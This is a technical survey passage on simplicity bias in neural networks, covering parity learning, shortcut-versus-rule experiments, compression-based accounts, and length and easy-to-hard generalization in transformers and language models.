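Without noise, a learner can avoid trying the sets one by one by using Gaussian elimination (the standard method for solving linear equations), which finds the right bits in a number of operations that grows with the cube of the input length. But partial guesses give gradient descent little help, because smaller parities are uncorrelated with the target. If the leap conjecture of Abbe and colleagues is correct, lengthening the input from 100 to 1,000 bits would increase the training time 10,000-fold without changing the sensitivity.

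PARITY on the full string is the opposite case. It has maximum sensitivity, but a learner doesn't have to find out which bits matter, because they all do. Amiri and colleagues stress this difference because results on the difficulty of one kind of parity don't carry over to the other.

Written steps can help with the search for the relevant bits as well as with sensitivity. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed a one-layer transformer that has to learn the parity of $k$ unknown bits out of $d$. They arranged the computation as a tree of $k-1$ steps, which is seven steps for 8 bits. The first steps give the parities of pairs of relevant bits, the next steps combine those results in pairs, and the last step gives the answer.

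Without the intermediate results, the problem is hard for any method that relies on slightly inexact gradients. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the gradient is almost the same whichever set of bits is the right one, and a tiny error can hide the difference. Kim and Suzuki prove that if $k$ grows in proportion to $d$, no such method can reliably find the right bits in a number of steps polynomial in $d$. The theorem assumes worst-case errors in the gradient and doesn't cover the parity of a fixed number of bits, such as four.

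If training supplies the correct intermediate results, a single gradient update is enough. With 100 bits of which 50 matter, there are about $10^{29}$ possible sets of relevant bits, but only 4,950 pairs that the first step could combine. The label for that step correlates only with the right pair, so the gradient points to it. The transformer can also learn without seeing the correct previous steps if it uses additional data to check its own intermediate results, and the number of updates then grows only logarithmically.

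The single update depends on a network designed for the task. Its attention is based only on position, and a fixed function turns the average of two bits into their parity, so the network has to learn only which positions to combine. More importantly, whoever provides the intermediate labels already knows which bits matter. Each step has low sensitivity, but the labels also spare the network most of the search for those bits.

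Without such labels, a model may struggle to find a chain of low-sensitivity steps even when one exists. In the path-star experiments, Frydenlund trained models to list the nodes of the correct arm in any order before giving the answer. The models could have worked backwards from the target, which is easy when training demonstrates it, but they didn't discover that order.

Other sources of difficulty have little to do with sensitivity. Questions about the capitals of France and Burkina Faso have nearly the same form, and in both, changing the country changes the correct answer. The question about Burkina Faso is harder for a model that has rarely seen the answer in its training text. Many MMLU subjects test this kind of knowledge, and a model that lacks the facts may get more questions wrong and also change its guesses more often when the options are reordered.

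## Experiments that set a simple shortcut against the intended rule

On real data, it is hard to show that a network uses a shortcut because the shortcut is simple. Nobody has a complete list of the features that predict the labels, let alone a measure of how simple each one is. Some researchers therefore build datasets in which two or more known features predict the label. After training a network, they test it on examples where those features point to different labels, to find out which one it relies on.

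### Straight and jagged boundaries

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate two classes. Each feature is a single number. A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so it needs one piece. A 5-slab feature alternates between the classes in five bands, so it needs four pieces, and a 7-slab feature needs six. This measure is close to frequency, because a label that alternates more often along a line contains higher frequencies.

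Their main dataset had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly by itself. After training, they scrambled a feature by giving each test example the value from another example drawn at random. The feature kept its usual range of values but carried no information about the label. A network's accuracy would fall to 50% if it relied only on that feature and would not change if it ignored the feature.

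Scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Scrambling all 49 slab features together had no effect on their accuracy or confidence. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and in a larger version with 249 slab features. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were learnable, but the networks did not use them when a simpler feature was available.

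Four image networks behaved in the same way on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the networks scored between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were scrambled and 1.00 when the photographs were scrambled. Yet one network, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

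In these tests, ignoring the complex features does not reduce accuracy as long as new examples resemble the training data. Shah and colleagues also tested a case in which it does. They made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of examples, so that it could predict at most 95% of labels correctly, and combined it with 7-slab features that always predicted the label correctly. Fully connected networks still relied only on the linear feature and reached about 94% to 95% accuracy on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised many of the training examples that the linear feature misclassified. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not solve the problem.

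In the noise-free versions, the choice among three optimizers and four activation functions, including tanh, also made no difference. In random networks, by contrast, tanh could weaken the bias considerably. Shah and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified dataset with one linear and one 3-slab feature, learns to rely almost entirely on the linear feature.

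A general preference for insensitive functions doesn't explain these results well. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all 50 features would be much harder to fool, because an attacker would have to alter many features. A small change could fool the trained networks, and 99.6% of that change went into the linear feature. In Vasudeva and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an attention layer relied on a majority vote when the vote was less sensitive than a single token. Shah and colleagues didn't test transformers, so the architecture may explain the difference.

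### Easy to extract or good at predicting

A shortcut may also win because it is more prominent in the input, even if its boundary is no simpler. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They built inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden features, a shortcut $z_s$ and an intended "core" feature $z_c$:

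$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c.$$

The vectors $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random unit vectors, and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature appears in the input. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matched it no more often than that.

Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, because it is also predictive. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than an ideal classifier would. When the two features were equally predictive, ReLU networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. The bias increased with depth and was very small in linear networks.

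Their theory for wide two-layer networks describes when availability outweighs predictivity. Let $\mu$ be the distance of a feature's average from zero, in standard deviations, so more predictive features have larger $\mu$. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the feature's amplification. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu\approx1.28$ and one of 85% to $\mu\approx1.04$, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times as large. A linear network has no such bias. The proof relies on several approximations, and the two features differ only in a ninth-order term, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

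Both features have straight boundaries here, so the measure used by Shah and colleagues would rate them as equally simple. But amplifying a feature lowers the frequency needed to distinguish its values. If the feature is 64 times as strong in the input, the network's output can vary 64 times more slowly along that direction and still separate them. The preference for available features may therefore be another case of spectral bias, which depends on how the inputs are arranged in input space.

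Size has a similar effect in images. Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer network (ResNet-18) on images of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label. The network favoured the circle when it was larger, even if its colour was less predictive. They also trained networks to tell water birds from land birds in composite photographs where the background usually matched the type of bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the birds or removing patches of background improved accuracy on these images.

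### Description length against excess bits

The experiments so far show that networks sometimes give up accuracy for simplicity, but not how much accuracy or at what amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose an exchange rate between the two. They add up the same two costs as Goldblum and colleagues did when compressing labels, one for describing a predictor $p$ and one for encoding the $N$ labels with it. Leaving out a part that is the same for every predictor, the expected cost is

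$$\text{cost}(p)=L(p)+N\cdot D(p).$$

$L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor. $D(p)$ is the average number of excess bits per label, compared with the best possible predictor. The hypothesis is that a trained network uses the predictor with the lowest total of description bits and excess bits.

Suppose that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.10 bits per label, while the intended rule takes 600 bits and wastes 0.02. The costs are $100+0.10N$ and $600+0.02N$, which are equal when

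$$N=\frac{600-100}{0.10-0.02}=6{,}250.$$

The shortcut gives the shorter total code until the number of examples reaches the crossover, after which the rule does. Doubling the difference in description length to 1,000 bits would double the crossover to 12,500 examples. Making the shortcut less reliable, so that it wastes 0.20 bits per label, would lower the crossover to about 2,800. If the shortcut fits the training labels exactly as well as the rule does, the denominator is zero and the shortcut gives the shorter total code for any amount of data.

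The intended rule isn't necessarily the best predictor of the training labels. In the example it wastes 0.02 bits per label, so some other predictor must do better. Let this third predictor use complex cues from the places where the data were collected, take 3,000 bits to describe and waste nothing:

| Training examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Complex local cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **200** | 620 | 3,000 |
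| 6,250 | **725** | **725** | 3,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,100 | **1,600** | 3,000 |
| 120,000 | 12,100 | **3,000** | **3,000** |
| 500,000 | 50,100 | 10,600 | **3,000** |

Of the three, the rule gives the shortest total description of the data only between 6,250 and 120,000 examples. With fewer examples, a simplicity bias leads the network to the shortcut. Within that range, the same bias keeps the network from relying on the complex cues, which would fail on data from elsewhere. Above 120,000 examples, there is enough data to justify the longer description of those cues, so the bias no longer prevents this reliance.

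### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested both crossovers on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. Each image came from one of two "environments". In one, green meant a small digit and red a large one, and in the other the meanings were reversed.

In the first scenario, 75% of the images came from the same environment, so colour alone gave the right label 75% of the time. This left about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while the digit's shape always gave the right label. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on many, as the account predicts.

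In the second scenario, the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a network that used only shape to 85% accuracy. The colours followed the flipped labels, so colour and environment together determined the label exactly, as a parity of the two. Environment alone did not predict it. A column of pixels at the edge of each image identified the environment, but a network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each environment, to use it.

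The networks relied most on the digit's shape when trained on an intermediate amount of data. With more images, they relied on the watermarks instead, which would be useless in an environment with new patterns. More data of the same kind made the networks worse at the intended task. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can act as regularisation. This would be hard to apply in practice, because it requires knowing where the favourable range begins and ends.

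To test the account quantitatively, the researchers needed a description length for each predictor. They scrambled all features but one, trained networks on increasingly large samples, and added up the excess prediction error before the networks had fully learned the remaining feature. By this measure, a predictor is simple if a network learns it from few examples. Across many versions of the task, the crossovers computed from these lengths had a correlation of 0.976 with the dataset sizes at which ordinary networks switched features. Networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from shape later when the set of watermarks was larger.

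The correlation is strong, but the measure of complexity isn't independent of what it explains, because it comes from training the same kind of network. The explanation therefore partly amounts to saying that networks prefer features they learn quickly. Still, it correctly predicts how much data is needed to outweigh that preference, which a general appeal to simplicity can't do. The method requires so many training runs that the networks had only two hidden layers. The theory also predicts a sudden switch, because each of its candidate predictors uses separate features, but the networks switched gradually.

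The account can also help interpret the case where networks did not use perfect slab features. A linear feature that is uninformative for 10% of examples requires about 0.1 extra bits per label. With 40,000 examples, the number Shah and colleagues used for the noise-free version, this comes to about 4,000 bits. The result therefore fits the account only if the slab rule takes at least 4,000 more bits to describe than the linear one. Measuring that difference, or adding much more data, would show whether the account applies to this case.

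### Learning from corrupted inputs

Noise in the inputs can make a wrong function the best predictor, even without a second feature. Peters and colleagues flipped random bits in the training inputs but kept the labels of the clean strings, and the networks had to recover the rule that produced those labels.

The best prediction for a noisy string is the most likely label given all the clean strings it could have come from. For example, if the rule returns 1 only for 111 and noise flips each bit with a 25% chance, a noisy 111 came from a clean 111 with a probability of only $0.75^3\approx0.42$, so the best prediction is 0. The best prediction for every other string is also 0. A network that predicts the labels of noisy strings as well as possible therefore always outputs 0, and its average sensitivity is 0 instead of the rule's 0.75.

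For parity and for the majority vote of an odd number of bits, the true rule remains the best predictor when the input is noisy. With four relevant bits and a 10% flip rate, for example, the noisy string has the original parity about 70% of the time. These are the rules that transformers recovered. For majorities of 3 or 5 relevant bits in strings of 20 to 50 bits, the median of 300 transformers did better at moderate noise than the best of 300 LSTMs. On the parity of 4 bits out of 20, some transformers learned the rule from noisy strings, but almost no LSTMs did.

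Random functions are different. For a random function of many bits, Peters and colleagues derive the average sensitivity of the best predictor at flip rate $p$. Divided by the number of bits, it is approximately

$$\frac1\pi\arccos\!\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}\right).$$

This gives about 0.43 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.34 at 20% and 0.24 at 30%, compared with 0.5 for the function itself. With noise, the best predictor averages the labels of neighbouring strings, which makes it less sensitive. A few functions are exceptions, but none appeared among millions of random samples.

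The researchers trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of a few bits, at flip rates up to 30%. The transformers predicted noisy strings almost as well as possible, with little overfitting, but typically failed on clean ones. They recovered the true function only when its sensitivity and error were both close to those of the best predictor for noisy strings.

This doesn't prove that simplicity bias caused the failures, because any learner that minimises error should prefer the less sensitive function when it also predicts the training data better. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this confound and designed another experiment to remove it.

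### The trap

They searched for a rule whose best noisy predictor is less sensitive but hardly more accurate. The one they chose depends on 8 bits and returns 1 if exactly three or four of them are ones. With a 20% flip rate, the best predictor returns 1 for two, three or four ones. A direct calculation shows how close the two are on noisy strings:

| | True rule (3 or 4 ones) | Trap (2, 3 or 4 ones) |
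|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.625 |
| Accuracy on noisy strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean strings | 100% | 89% |

The data barely distinguish the two functions, so a bias can determine which one a model learns. Transformers moved towards the trap, the function with lower sensitivity, while LSTMs memorised the training data and learned neither function. This is better evidence that the preference for low sensitivity matters, although the trap is also slightly more accurate.

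The researchers then added a term to the training loss that depends on sensitivity, and some transformers escaped the trap. The paper's abstract calls this term a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions, but the main text describes it as a penalty on low sensitivity and gives it as $-\lambda I$, where $I$ is the network's average sensitivity. Subtracting $\lambda I$ from the loss rewards sensitivity. Only this version fits the explanation, since the true rule is more sensitive than the shortcut and a penalty on high sensitivity would push the network further towards the trap.

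The remedy worked only for a narrow range of $\lambda$, and the right value would be hard to choose without knowing the true rule. It also failed when the wrong function had a larger advantage. For example, when the true rule is the majority of four bits, with ties counted as 1 and a flip rate of 32%, the best predictor on noisy strings is OR on the same four bits. OR is about 2 percentage points more accurate than majority on noisy strings but wrong on a quarter of clean ones. Rewarding sensitivity did not help transformers recover the majority rule.

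### When the bias favours the rule

Simplicity bias favours the intended rule if the competing rules are more complex, or if enough training examples contradict the simpler ones. If those examples are too rare to outweigh the difference in complexity, it favours the shortcut. More data of the same kind doesn't help if the wrong function predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does, as with noisy inputs.

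In one experiment, weakening the bias toward dominant features helped only when the dominant feature was the wrong one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer, on digit images with an added pixel that also indicates the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD was better at learning to use the digit. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook it. The paper attributes this to SGD concentrating on the more dominant feature while Muon learns both at once.

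All these designs require researchers to decide in advance what counts as a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because no general definition of a feature existed. In real data, features overlap and each may be only partly predictive, so a network can combine several instead of choosing one. The noise experiments are also artificial, because they flip bits independently and often at high rates. At rates below about 10%, the best noisy predictor for their small random functions was usually the true rule.

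Most of the networks were also small and trained from scratch. Pretraining could change the outcome, because a network that has already learned to recognise shapes needs fewer new examples to use them. Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining lowers the description length of complex rules. Hermann and colleagues found that pretraining on a large collection of photographs reduced reliance on backgrounds but did not eliminate it.

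The compression formula includes the number of examples but not how long a network trains on them. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Charton and Kempe on transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. With a fixed training budget, the transformers could learn faster from a small set of repeated examples than from a larger set used only once.

A simplicity bias can also cause harm without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can perform worse on some groups than others just because those groups are harder to learn, even when every group is equally represented. Scrambling features would not reveal this, since the network may be using the intended features for every group.

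## Training on easy inputs and testing on hard ones

The conflict experiments relied on examples where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. A trainer can't always put such examples in the training set, because they may be too hard for anyone to label reliably. The network then trains only on easy inputs, where a cruder rule may be right every time.

### Twelve easy strings

Suppose the intended rule is PARITY on 11 bits, but the trainer can label only the 12 strings with at most one 1. PARITY and OR both give 0 for the string of zeros and 1 for the other 11. OR also gives 1 for all 2,036 harder strings, but PARITY gives 0 for the 1,023 of them with an even number of ones. A network that has learned OR is therefore wrong on slightly more than half of the harder strings.

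A preference for low sensitivity leads to OR. Every function that fits the easy strings must change its output on the 11 bit flips that connect the string of zeros to its neighbours. OR changes its output only on those flips, so it has the lowest average sensitivity of any function that fits, about 0.011, compared with 11 for PARITY.

The two programs are almost the same length. A machine with two states, 0 and 1, can compute either rule by reading the string bit by bit and reporting its final state. For both rules it starts in state 0, ignores zeros and moves to state 1 at the first 1. At a second 1, the machine for OR stays in state 1, while the machine for PARITY returns to state 0. The two programs differ only in that instruction, and no easy string contains a second 1.

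With bits written as 0 and 1, the linear function $x_1+\dots+x_{11}$ also equals the label on all 12 easy strings. In ordinary arithmetic, if every total above ½ counts as a 1, the sum gives the same labels as OR on every string, but in arithmetic where $1+1=0$, it is PARITY. In either arithmetic, the 12 easy examples are exactly enough to determine the constant and the 11 coefficients of a linear function. Easy data can therefore be enough to recover the intended rule for every hard input, if the learner's simplicity bias suits the rule.

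### The minimum-degree interpolator

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study what networks compute on a part of the input space that is entirely missing from training. They find that several kinds of network come close to the minimum-degree interpolator, the function that fits the training data with as little weight as possible on high-degree parities. To compare two functions, one adds up the squared coefficients at each degree,

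$$W_k(f)=\sum_{|S|=k}\hat f(S)^2,$$

and looks at the highest degree where the totals differ. The function with the smaller total there has the lower "degree profile". Exactly one function that fits the data has the lowest profile of all.

One of their examples is a majority vote of three people, with votes coded as $+1$ and $-1$. In the training data, the first two people never both vote $-1$. The minimum-degree interpolator is then

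$$\tfrac12\big(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3\big),$$

which fits all the training votes without the cubic term of the true majority function. If the first two people do both vote $-1$, its sign follows the third person's vote, so it gives the wrong winner when that vote is $+1$.

For PARITY, Abbe and colleagues prove that if the training set contains all strings with at most $r$ ones, exactly one function of degree $r$ or less fits it. In the example with 11 bits and $r=1$, that function is $x_1+\dots+x_{11}-10$ when bits and labels are coded as $\pm1$. This is the linear function from before, whose sign agrees with OR. Its values are much further from PARITY than its signs suggest, falling as low as −21. Its mean squared error over all strings is 112, whereas a network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1.

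A trainer who can label somewhat harder strings still has the same problem. The degree-$r$ function depends only on the number of ones, and all $r$ of its sign changes occur on the training strings. It therefore gives every harder string the same label as strings with $r$ ones. The least sensitive function that fits the training labels does the same.

| Most ones in a training string | Training strings | Harder strings | Errors on harder strings |
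|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2,036 | 1,023 (50%) |
| 2 | 67 | 1,981 | 1,013 (51%) |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 638 (62%) |
| 9 | 2,036 | 12 | 11 (92%) |

In the last row, the learner has seen over 99% of all strings and still gets nearly all the remaining ones wrong.

### Where the minimum-degree result holds

Abbe and colleagues prove that random features models, in which only the last layer is trained, learn the minimum-degree interpolator. With $d$ input bits, a random feature has a squared coefficient of roughly $d^{-k}$ on any given parity of $k$ bits, so the squared size of the last layer's weights must be about $d^k$ to produce that parity. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, so when the training data leave a choice between parities, the model learns the one that requires the smallest weights. Yang and Salman's eigenvalues also shrink at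 a rate of roughly $d^{-k}$, but they determine how fast a network learns a parity rather than which one it learns.

The theorem requires suitable activation functions and assumes that the number of features goes to infinity and that the target depends on a fixed number of bits while the total number of bits grows. With ReLU the bias is weaker and does not reliably favor, for example, a parity of three bits over one of four. The other two proofs cover linear networks, one with a separate chain of weights for each input and the other with two fully connected layers. They apply only when the target is linear and one bit never changes during training.

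For transformers, the evidence is experimental. Transformer encoders learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator on three 15-bit target functions. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers kept part of the higher-degree solution. Results for transformers with causal attention, where each position sees only earlier ones, depended on where the relevant bits were. The researchers trained causal transformers without positional encodings on the parity of two bits, with one of them held fixed. In two of the eight arrangements tested, about half of the learned function was still the correct two-bit parity.

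The random features theorem doesn't cover PARITY on the whole string because every bit matters. In an experiment on 15 bits, a fully connected network put less weight on the full parity when its training strings contained fewer ones, as the theory would suggest. But an encoder trained on the parity of four bits, with one of them fixed, almost recovered the true function when the input had no other bits. As the researchers added irrelevant bits, the encoder switched to the simpler function. The minimum-degree interpolator is therefore a better guide to sparse functions than to functions that use the whole input.

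Abbe and colleagues also use the bias to speed up training. Their Degree-Curriculum algorithm starts with strings that contain few ones and adds strings with more ones each time the training error falls below a threshold. At each stage, the network can build on the lower-degree parities it has already learned. A fully connected network learned the parity of 30 bits with this curriculum but failed without it, even with 100,000 examples. The curriculum still needs hard examples, because its last stage includes strings with any number of ones.

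They also tried to correct the bias by penalising a transformer when rearranging the input bits changed its output. On one 15-bit target with a cyclic symmetry, this reduced the error on unseen inputs from 8.14 to 0.95. The penalty wouldn't help in the example with 12 easy strings, because the order of the bits doesn't affect OR or PARITY.

### Longer strings

Inputs can also be hard because they are long. In tests of length generalization, a network trains on strings up to a certain length and is then tested on the same rule with longer ones. Transformers typically fail these tests for PARITY and succeed for MAJORITY. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found that transformers did no better than chance on PARITY once the strings were five tokens longer than in training. On a version of MAJORITY with 52 symbols, in which the answer is the most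 common symbol, models trained on sequences of at most 10 symbols reached a median accuracy of 50% on sequences of 60, where random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

Minimum degree does not explain this difference between MAJORITY and PARITY. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a minimum-degree interpolator ignores every input position that stays constant during training. If short strings are padded to full length, such a learner would ignore the later positions and fail on both functions. Average sensitivity, however, differs between the two functions, and Hahn and Rofin's sharpness theorem explains why transformers that compute PARITY become fragile as strings get longer.

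Zhou and colleagues instead propose measuring complexity by the length of a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Each line of a program takes at most one layer. Their restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that seem hard to learn. It has no loops and stores only small integers, and its programs can compare positions or move to the next one but can't do other arithmetic with them. Their working model is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. If that program is also correct for longer inputs, the transformer will generalise to them.

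The results on seven tasks agreed with the model. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on counting, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols, all of which have short RASP-L programs. They failed on PARITY, addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols, for which the researchers could find no simple program. Writing out intermediate steps helped with PARITY, as in other experiments. But on the most-common-symbol task, a scratchpad that listed how often each symbol occurred reduced accuracy. The researchers think this happened because producing the list requires a longer RASP-L program than producing the answer.

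The conjecture also requires that no shorter program be right on the training inputs but wrong elsewhere. In sums of random numbers, for example, a carry rarely passes through many digits, so a program that handles only short carries is nearly always right. Transformers trained on such sums, with letters marking matching digits, could add longer random numbers but failed when a carry ran through the whole number. Zhou and colleagues then made long carries common in the training data without making the sums longer. A program that handled only short carries could not fit this data, and the networks learned to handle carries longer than any they had seen.

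### A disagreement over AND

Zhou and colleagues tested a case where RASP-L and minimum degree predict different results. The target was AND on 20 bits, which returns 1 only if all the bits are 1. Each training string had at most one zero, always among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. Each test string also had at most one zero, but always among the last five bits. A minimum-degree interpolator would ignore the last five bits and return 1 for every test string, but the transformer got all of them right.

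Their explanation is that AND takes one line of RASP-L, which searches the whole string for a 0, and that ignoring five of the positions would make the program longer. Abbe and colleagues respond in the journal version of their paper that this is a boundary case because every input bit matters. In their own experiments, the bias towards low degree returned when the input contained enough irrelevant bits.

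The result is evidence against minimum degree in this setting, but it doesn't show that program length is the right measure, because a bias toward low sensitivity also predicts it. On random strings, AND over all 20 bits is 24 times less sensitive than AND over the first 15, because it outputs 1 less often.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest RASP-L program for a task is probably intractable, so they can't say in advance how varied the training data must be. A task that seems to have no short program may have one that nobody has found. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) expects large transformers with random weights to mix many computations chaotically, and doubts that a task will be easy to learn just because a short RASP program solves it.

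### A proof for an idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a formal version of the conjecture. They used C-RASP, a language in which a program can count the positions that meet a condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. MAJORITY is easy to write in C-RASP, but they proved that no C-RASP program computes PARITY, even one that can use certain information about positions.

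The theorem concerns an idealised learner that sees every input up to length $n/2$ and chooses a transformer for inputs up to length $n$. Among the transformers that fit the inputs it has seen, it chooses one with a nearly minimal penalty. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of purely positional attention. If a C-RASP program computes the rule, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length $n$ once $n$ is large enough.

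The proof works by elimination. The penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to consider, and every wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so training on longer and longer strings eventually rules them all out. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that strings of any particular length will rule out a shortcut. Huang and colleagues give no practical estimate of the length required, and ordinary training doesn't include the learner's penalty.

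They also trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, the networks generalised when the task had a C-RASP program and did poorly when it didn't. The researchers chose the training settings by checking performance on strings of up to 100 symbols, so inputs longer than the training strings had some influence on the networks' designs.

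One of the failures shows that low average sensitivity is not enough for length generalization. The task is to decide, for a string of "a", "b" and "e", whether the last symbol other than "e" is a "b". In a random string, the answer nearly always depends on the last few symbols, so average sensitivity stays low however long the string is. Transformers still failed to generalize reliably to longer strings, and the rule has no C-RASP program.

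More recent work extends this approach. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes guarantees for a related language, C\*-RASP. These guarantees also assume an idealised learner. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account so far, but notes that it leaves several problems open. It also gives a polynomial guarantee for strings written in a compressed form.

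*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) instead changes the architecture so that the same layers run repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder inputs. With a loop, a short program can solve PARITY by repeating one step, and the looped networks generalised to longer inputs better than the baselines.

### Language models trained on easy questions

The networks in these experiments learned their tasks from scratch. A pretrained language model may already be able to answer hard questions, in which case a few easy examples only have to bring out that ability. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on science questions, trivia and mathematical word problems. They rated difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Their main measure compares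 three accuracies on hard questions:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}.$$

"Easy" and "Hard" are the model's accuracies after it has seen easy or hard examples, and "Unsupervised" is its accuracy without examples. If these are 58%, 60% and 50%, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap between "Unsupervised" and "Hard".

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 (2023), easy examples in the prompt usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The share fell as the difference in difficulty grew. On college-level science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples 57%. Easy examples could even work better than hard ones when the hard ones were more often mislabelled. In one test where hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones, easy data gave better results once at least 10% of the easy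 labels were wrong.

Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples elicit knowledge from pretraining. They suggest that the model may learn to rely on an internal representation of whether a statement is true. Trivial questions in the same format gave different results, so the examples did more than show the format of the answers. But the researchers couldn't rule out that some test questions were in the models' pretraining data.

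The more recent *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reported less encouraging results. It sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, based on how well models answered them. Performance declined as the difference between training and test levels grew, even when models trained on hard questions and were tested on easy ones. A shortcut that works only on easy inputs would not explain the decline from hard to easy, so part of the overall decline probably comes from other differences between the levels.

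Performance on hard inputs also depends on the training method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler instances of its tasks. The models improved on harder instances with every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, worked best. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains one model to evaluate answers to easy problems, then uses it to rank or reward another model's answers to hard ones. This can work if the ability to recognise a good solution carries over to harder problems better than the ability to produce one.

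These studies measure how well models perform, so they don't show whether a model that did well on hard questions had learned the simplest rule that fitted the easy ones. Hase and colleagues use minimum description length, but to measure how hard a question is for a model, based on the model's loss. The complexity levels in the Qwen study also describe individual problems, not the rules that models learned.

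### Is the general rule or the shortcut simpler?

One view is that simplicity bias should help a network generalize from easy inputs to hard ones, because a single rule for all inputs usually has a shorter description than separate rules for easy and hard inputs. For example, a program that computes PARITY on strings with at most one 1 and looks up arbitrary answers for all the others would be far longer than a program that computes PARITY on every string. Abbe and colleagues suggest for similar reasons that a preference for short descriptions or symmetry would often suit reasoning tasks better than a preference for low degree. In the AND experiment, the general rule was simpler than the restricted one, and the transformer learned the general rule.

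The opposing view is that training on easy inputs never penalises a shortcut for the mistakes it would make on hard ones. In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, more easy examples give no advantage to the longer of two rules that fit the labels equally well. A shortcut such as OR is also a single rule for all inputs, with no list of exceptions. The argument for general rules therefore counts against patchwork functions, but not against a crude rule that also applies to every input.

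So the disagreement depends on which measure of simplicity a network follows. For the 12 easy strings, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | PARITY | OR | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 11 | 0.011 | OR |
| LZ complexity of the truth table | 231 | 27.5 | OR |
| RASP-L program | No short one known | One line, as for AND | OR |
| Machine that reads one bit at a time | Two states | Two states | Neither |
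| Degree when $1+1=0$ | 1 | 11 | PARITY |

Transformer experiments mostly support the measures that favour OR here. These measures are less of a problem for MAJORITY, as long as the training data rule out simpler competitors such as FIRST.

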